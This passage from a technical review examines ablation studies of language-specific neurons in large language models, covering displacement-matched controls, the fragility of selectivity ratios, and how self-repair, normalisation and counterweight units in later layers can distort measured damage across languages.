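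The languages an intervention harms can depend on the value it inserts. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* raised the activations of LAPE's neurons instead of ablating them, fixing each neuron at the highest average activation it had reached on any sentence in its own language. On XWinograd, a test of common-sense reasoning, average accuracy in the neurons' own language changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points across six models, while accuracy in the other languages fell by 3.4 to 7.2 points. The inserted values were fairly normal for a neuron's own language but unusually high for the others, so the drop doesn't show that the other languages need these neurons.

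### A fairer comparison

A fairer control would match the displacement separately for each test language. Let $n$ be a selected neuron, $r_n$ its replacement, $\mu_{n,j}$ its average on language $j$ and $\sigma_n$ its standard deviation. The ablation moves it on language $j$ by

$$d_{n,j} = \frac{r_n - \mu_{n,j}}{\sigma_n}$$

While the model reads text in language $j$, the experimenter would set the matched random neuron $m$ to $\mu_{m,j} + d_{n,j}\,\sigma_m$. In the example, this moves the random neuron by two standard deviations on Japanese and by 0.13 on English and French. This control needs a different constant for each test language, which is easy because the experimenter knows what language the text is in.

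Off-target damage from the random neurons would probably fall below 0.013. If it fell to 0.004, for instance, the selected neurons would show an excess of 0.002 instead of −0.007. Measuring such small differences would require many more than three random draws. The experimenter should also match the combined displacement of the residual stream.

Another option is to match on damage. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) does a version of this, removing more and more random neurons to find how many cause the same collapse as a small selected set. For language neurons, the experimenter would ablate more random neurons until the damage to Japanese matched that from the selected set, then compare the damage to French. This would show which ablation does less collateral damage for the same effect on the target language. The control should still match displacement in each language, or ablation would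 again move the random neurons further in French than the selected ones.

The experimenter could also replace activations only when they fall in the range typical of the target. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares this with replacing the same neurons' activations everywhere, in a Llama-3.2-3B model that sorts news articles by topic. For one topic, both interventions lowered accuracy by about 92 percentage points, but perplexity rose by 0.64 with the restricted intervention and 3.16 with the unrestricted one. Accuracy on the other topics fell by about 28 points under both interventions, so the restriction protected general prediction much better than it protected the other topics.

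### Reading and arithmetic scores

The researchers also measured accuracy on Belebele in all seven languages and on MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems, in five. They used the non-target mean for both selection methods. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, and negative numbers are gains.

| Model and selection method | Belebele, target language | Belebele, other languages | MGSM, target language | MGSM, other languages |
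|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, overlap | 4.94 | −0.02 | 9.44 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE | 2.75 | 0.07 | 6.96 | 0.88 |
| SmolLM3-3B-Base, overlap | 5.56 | 0.15 | 7.76 | −0.40 |
| SmolLM3-3B-Base, LAPE | 2.46 | 0.14 | 3.60 | 0.06 |

The intact Llama model averaged 47.0% on Belebele, where guessing gives 25%. The 4.94-point drop in the target language is about 22% of its score above chance, while no other language lost more than 2.40 points.

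Few off-target answers changed on Belebele, so the near-zero average loss is unlikely to be the result of many gains and losses cancelling out. With the overlap method's neurons, 153 of Llama's 37,800 off-target answers went from right to wrong and 161 went from wrong to right. Together, these changes affected 0.8% of off-target answers, compared with 14.5% of answers in the target languages.

MGSM was less stable, perhaps because the model has to write out its reasoning. Ablating the overlap method's neurons changed about 4.8% of off-target answers between right and wrong, and ablating LAPE's changed 11%, although the net losses were below one point. The average understates how much the ablation disturbed the other languages, especially for LAPE's neurons.

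These results make it less likely that the small NLL changes concealed large losses on tasks. They don't show how much off-target damage the choice of replacement value prevented, since all the ablations used the non-target mean, and the researchers did not test random neurons on either benchmark.

### A selectivity of 460 from a change of 0.001

The study reports a selectivity of 460.62 on FLORES+ for the 989 Llama neurons that both LAPE and the overlap method selected as single-language neurons. The average on-target change was 0.395, and the average off-target change is given as 0.001. These figures would give a ratio of 395, so the unrounded off-target change must have been about 0.00086.

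Tiny differences in that number change the ratio dramatically:

| Average off-target NLL change | Rounded to three decimals | Selectivity with an on-target change of 0.395 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00050 | 0.001 | 790 |
| 0.00086 | 0.001 | 459 |
| 0.00130 | 0.001 | 304 |
| 0.00200 | 0.002 | 198 |

Off-target changes of 0.00086 and 0.0005 both raise perplexity by less than 0.1%. The collateral damage is practically the same, but the selectivities are 459 and 790.

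Gains and losses can also cancel in the denominator. Suppose six off-target languages change by 0.030, −0.030, 0.002, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001. Their average is 0.001, so the selectivity is 395. Averaging the absolute changes instead gives 0.011, for a selectivity of 36.

The study reports two different selectivity scores on Wikipedia for the same 2,972 single-language neurons in Llama, 198 in one comparison and 273.7 in another. The lower score matches the ratio of the two averages, since 1.198 divided by 0.006 is about 200. The higher one may be an average of seven separate ratios, though the paper does not explain the difference. Reporting the on-target and off-target changes separately, with enough decimal places and a measure of their uncertainty, would avoid these problems.

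### Neurons shared between languages

The multi-language sets more directly test the pairs that Tang and colleagues reported in 2024, because they separate shared neurons from those specific to one language. The largest set in Llama-3.1-8B contains 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese. Replacing them with their average over the other five languages raised Wikipedia NLL by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. On FLORES+, the increases were 1.12 and 0.89.

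Chinese depends on this shared set more than Japanese does. Of the 403 neurons that the method associates with Chinese, only 27 belong to Chinese alone, which is why ablating those did so little damage. Japanese has 247 neurons of its own, and replacing them did more damage to Japanese than replacing the shared set. The researchers attribute the shared neurons to the characters that the two writing systems have in common, but they did not test this by changing the script.

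They did not run the displacement-matched control on the shared sets. Still, ablating random sets of up to 915 neurons raised on-target NLL by at most 0.028 on average, so moving 232 ordinary neurons a similar distance would be very unlikely to change it by 1.24. Ablating the Chinese–Japanese set also substantially harmed the 70-billion-parameter Llama's performance in both languages.

The French–Spanish set has a much weaker effect. Its 129 neurons are about 13% of those associated with French and 15% of those associated with Spanish, and the researchers describe its contribution as marginal. Replacing the single-language sets raised the NLL by 1.208 in French and 1.843 in Spanish. The model therefore has neurons that matter a great deal to one of these languages but can be replaced with little effect on the other.

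However, the size of the shared set depends on the selection rule. The method from *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* has a separate category for neurons shared by several but not all languages, and it assigned 467 neurons to French and Spanish in the same model. The overlap method requires both languages to be clearly separate from all five others, including English, so it leaves out neurons that French and Spanish also share, more loosely, with other languages. The French–Spanish damage in 2024 was largest in written answers, but the researchers tested the shared sets only on NLL.

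## Compensation by later layers after an ablation

Even when a control ablation changes the activations of random neurons by as much as the main ablation changes those of the selected neurons, later layers may react differently to the two. When researchers ablate one component of a language model, later components often offset part of the damage, an effect known as self-repair. If self-repair offsets more of the damage in some languages than in others, an ablation could look selective when it isn't.

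### Direct and total damage

Suppose a set of neurons directly adds 1.0 to the logit of the correct next token (a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities). If an experimenter ablates the neurons and nothing else changes, the logit falls by 1.0, which is the direct damage. But the ablation also alters the residual stream that later components read. If their contributions to the logit rise by 0.4, the measured drop is only 0.6, which is the total damage.

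Later components can also make the loss worse. Some may turn the neurons' signal into further support for the correct token. If that support falls by 0.3 and nothing offsets it, the total damage rises from 1.0 to 1.3.

The perplexity increases and benchmark losses in language-neuron experiments are all total damage. They don't show how much the later layers offset or added.

### An attention layer that takes over

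McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays. They ablated one whole attention or feed-forward layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts. They measured how much each remaining layer directly added to the logit of the token the intact model preferred.

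"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that when attention layer 18 was ablated on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper names this effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Many late feed-forward layers also changed. In the intact model they lowered the logit that the attention layers had raised, and after the ablation they lowered it less. For example, if one layer adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, the logit rises by 0.3. Ablating the first layer removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

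At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how later layers responded, and nearly all of that response came from the feed-forward layers. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause of self-repair.

### Normalisation and a few neurons

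Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

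Some of this happens without any later layer. Just before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream is scaled up. If the factor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and no later component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

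For example, if the correct token has a logit of 15, a head adds 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the direct loss, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda checked the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they used its mean output, and 100% when they used zero. Zeroing a head that supported the correct token could even raise that token's logit, because the rescaling outweighed the loss of the head's contribution. This might account for some of the small falls in perplexity that Verma and colleagues saw after zeroing neurons, though they did not record the normalisation factor.

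On average, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough, partly because they had to restrict each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

Some of the remaining self-repair came from small numbers of feed-forward neurons that had counteracted the head in the intact model and did so less after the ablation. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensated on different text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

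Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. At other times, later components did worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

These ablations removed attention heads or whole layers, whereas language-neuron experiments mostly remove feed-forward neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) fixed single neurons at their means and compared the change in loss with and without the normalisation factor held constant. Holding the factor constant made a substantial difference for six "entropy neurons", chosen because they seemed to act mainly through normalisation, but no significant difference for 100 random neurons. Ablating random neurons as a control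 could therefore cause almost no compensation through normalisation even when ablating the selected neurons causes a lot, so subtracting the control result would not remove the effect of that compensation.

### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating units were already opposing the ablated component, and that the ablation only removes what they were opposing. On this account, the model is not reacting to damage, as the name "self-repair" suggests.

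Ahmad and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, pairs of statements that differed in a single detail that made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then changed the core neurons' activations by controlled amounts.

They express each change as a dose, $\lambda$. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, $m$ is the midpoint between them and $v$ is the replacement value, then

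$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement in the pair. Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement, 2 on the false one, and 3 on average over the reference text.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
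|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Mean (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −3 | +3 |

In this example, zero ablation reverses the signal on the true statement and makes it three times as strong. On the false statement, where the low activation is itself the signal, it triples the signal in its normal direction. Mean ablation is neutral here only because the mean equals this pair's midpoint. In the actual data, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value on pairs whose two activations were close together.

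At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit $r$ supported the correct verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner statement at the same dose, and recorded how far the model's margin for the correct answer fell. Within the range from −1 to +1, the contribution $E_r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

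The slope $\gamma_r$ is the unit's response to the core neuron, and $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution at a dose of zero. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core signal weakens, and a unit with a positive slope is a relay.

A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B is a clear counterweight. Its contribution, summed over true and false statements, was −2.1 in the intact model, opposing the correct verdict, and +1.1 with the core neurons at their partner values. A line through these two points has a slope of −1.6 and crosses zero at a dose of about −0.3. An experimenter who compared only the intact and fully swapped models would see the contribution change from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, and could easily mistake the neuron for a backup that became active after the swap.

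The intermediate doses help separate the two explanations. A unit that responded only to serious damage would stay flat at first and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The typical prediction error was 9% of the unit's range. Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The high share of counterweights may not hold for units in general, because the researchers looked only at units whose output vectors promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity.

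The line also fails at large doses. At −7, the Gemma neuron contributed +3.9, but the line predicts nearly 11. The line therefore isn't reliable for the zero ablation in the example, at −3.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three units that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the 4.5% comes from moving a neuron's value towards or past its partner's, which need not reduce the residual stream's norm. Ahmad and colleagues say the bound doesn't apply to deletions.

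Whole layers also appear to oppose each other in unmodified models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, the two additions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, which means the second cancels about a fifth of the first if the two vectors have equal length. The pattern appeared during pretraining, and the cancellation rose roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's output. Removing part of that output should therefore also remove some of the cancellation.

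However, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe self-repair as the activation of dormant backups. They used the name-completion task on which Li and Janson had tested GPT-2 small. The correct name's lead over the competing name was 2.57, and ablating the three attention heads that mainly supply the correct name reduced it by only 0.28. Ablating eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

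The two accounts are closer than they sound. If a unit has $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$, it contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.5 at a dose of zero and 1.0 at a dose of −1. It looks dormant in the intact model, but it responds to even a small change in the core signal. Gong and colleagues tested each candidate only with the main heads present and with them removed, which can't distinguish this unit from one that switches on abruptly. When Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on the same task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. This doesn't rule out abrupt switching elsewhere.

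Their main evidence comes from one true/false task, read at a single answer token. Languages are a harder case because there are more than two, so a later unit that separates Japanese from French would receive a different dose from one that separates Japanese from Chinese. The formula still gives a rough idea of what might happen. The Japanese neuron from the earlier example averages 1.8 on Japanese and 0.4 on French, and its non-target mean is 0.3. Replacing its activation with 0.3 is a dose of −1.14 on Japanese text and +1.14 on French text, which is close to a full swap on Japanese and almost no change on French. No one has tested this, but if counterweights exist for this signal, they would offset damage mainly in Japanese, and the measured selectivity would be too low.

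### When compensation differs between languages

Unequal compensation can distort selectivity in either direction. In this invented example, an experimenter ablates Japanese neurons and measures the loss on Japanese and French:

| Case | Japanese: direct − offset = total | French: direct − offset = total | Selectivity from direct damage | Selectivity from total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger compensation in French | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
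| Stronger compensation in Japanese | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0.2 − 0.0 = 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

Later layers can compensate for an ablation more in one language than in another, so the measured damage may not reflect how much the neurons directly support each language. An ablation can appear specific to Japanese even though the neurons directly support both languages equally, if later layers compensate more in the other language. Compensation can also hide most of the difference when the neurons directly support Japanese five times as much as the other language.

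Normalisation could create such a gap because it amplifies the logit that remains after the ablation. Suppose correct tokens have an average logit of 15 in English and 8 in Hindi, and an ablation directly removes 0.5 from both. If the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the English logit falls by 0.21 and the Hindi logit by 0.35.

The effect on NLL could be larger or smaller than this, because rescaling also changes the logits of the wrong tokens. A small increase in scale lowers the NLL only if the correct token's logit is above the probability-weighted average of all the logits. Rescaling therefore tends to help where the model was predicting well, and can add to the damage where it was predicting badly.

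### Holding later components at their clean values

An experimenter can separate direct damage from compensation with three runs on the same text:

1. Run the intact model and save the output of every component, along with the final normalisation factor.
2. Ablate the chosen neurons and let the rest of the model respond. The loss is the total damage.
3. Ablate the same neurons again, but hold everything else at the saved values. The loss is the direct damage.

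Language neurons are spread over many layers, so the third run has to hold every unselected unit constant, including those between the selected neurons. Direct damage minus total damage gives the net compensation, which is negative if the later components increased the damage. A fourth run that lets only the normalisation factor vary would show how much of the change comes from rescaling.

Gong and colleagues used a narrower version of this test. They removed the three main heads and fixed the backup heads identified by their method to the outputs those heads produce in the intact model. The correct name's lead then fell sharply, so the backup heads had been providing much of the compensation.

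The test is easiest to interpret for neurons near the output. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers caused large total damage but almost no direct damage, because those layers mainly provide input to later ones. Holding the rest of the model constant would make the many second-layer neurons on Tang and colleagues' LLaMA-2 lists look almost useless, even if the model can't process the language without them. Direct damage would be more informative in Llama-3.1-8B, where LAPE's neurons are mostly in the second half of the model.

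Net compensation can also hide two large effects that cancel. If some later components offset 0.5 of the damage and others add 0.5, direct and total damage are equal. Freezing one later block at a time would help reveal this. The frozen run is also artificial, because it combines an ablated residual stream with outputs that later layers computed from an intact one.

Total damage is the right measure of what deleting neurons would do to a model, because the later layers would still be there and users would benefit from any compensation they provided. If removing the Japanese neurons causes a direct loss of 1.0 in French, but later layers reduce it to 0.3, the collateral damage is 0.3. The direct loss matters for a different claim, that the intact model did not use those neurons for French.

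### Grammar neurons in bilingual models

The nearest multilingual evidence comes from *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, which trained small 12-layer models from scratch on English and one of 15 other languages. The researchers identified the 5% of attention and feed-forward units most relevant to English grammar, about 3,200 per model, and set them to zero. Accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair of English sentences then fell by up to 3%. Zeroing random units lowered it by less than 1%, averaged over five draws.

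The researchers also ablated coordinates of the residual stream after each layer. This lowered accuracy, but ablating the selected coordinates lowered it no more than ablating random ones. The result changed when they preceded each English test sentence with its translation in the model's other language. The units relevant to grammar were then concentrated in the last layers instead of the middle ones, and ablating the selected coordinates lowered accuracy by nearly 5%.

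The researchers attribute the difference to self-repair. They say later layers can compensate for damage in the early or middle layers, but damage near the output leaves no layers to compensate. This fits the finding that ablating random coordinates also did more damage when a translation was present. But the translation changed both the input and the set of selected units, so the larger loss might have come from either. Without the translation, ablating the selected coordinates did no more damage than ablating random ones, and self-repair explains this only if later layers compensated more for the selected ones. The researchers did not test this by holding later layers constant.

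Even if self-repair is the right explanation, the experiment studied English grammar, not neurons selected for a language. It measured the ablations' effect only on English, so it can't show whether compensation is equal across languages.

### Fallback languages

Gurgurov and colleagues found something that looks more like a backup system when they pushed language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to negative values. They switched off one widely used language after another while asking the model questions in English.

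With the English neurons off, the model answered some questions in Spanish, French or Russian. When the researchers also turned off the French neurons, the answers shifted mainly to Russian, with some in Italian, Spanish and Arabic. Turning off the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese neurons as well led to more answers in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Once the German, Russian and Arabic neurons were off too, the model answered in Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. At every stage, some answers were still in English, Spanish and French. Mistral Nemo showed a similar pattern with a slightly different order of languages.

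Gurgurov and colleagues interpret this as evidence of an internal fallback mechanism. But the output language can change without any later component compensating. Suppose the first word of an answer could be English, Spanish or Russian, with these logits:

| First word | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 84% | 2 | 21% |
| Spanish | 3 | 11% | 3 | 58% |
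| Russian | 2 | 4% | 2 | 21% |

The intervention directly lowers the English logit by 3 and changes nothing else. Spanish becomes the most likely language only because English has dropped below it. Once the model has written a Spanish word, further Spanish becomes more likely.

A fallback also differs from self-repair in its result. Self-repair would restore the model's ability to answer in English, whereas here the model stops using English but can still give some answer, possibly because other parts of the model handle the content. Similarly, when the Llama model in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* switched to another language, the answers that were coherent still addressed the question.

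Gurgurov and colleagues could have looked for compensation by measuring how much later components directly added to the Spanish word's logit before and after ablating the English neurons. In the example, those contributions are the same in both runs. If they rose, later layers would be helping to produce the switch to Spanish, which would not repair the model's English. If there were compensation for the English loss, the English logit would fall less than in a run with the other components held at their clean values.
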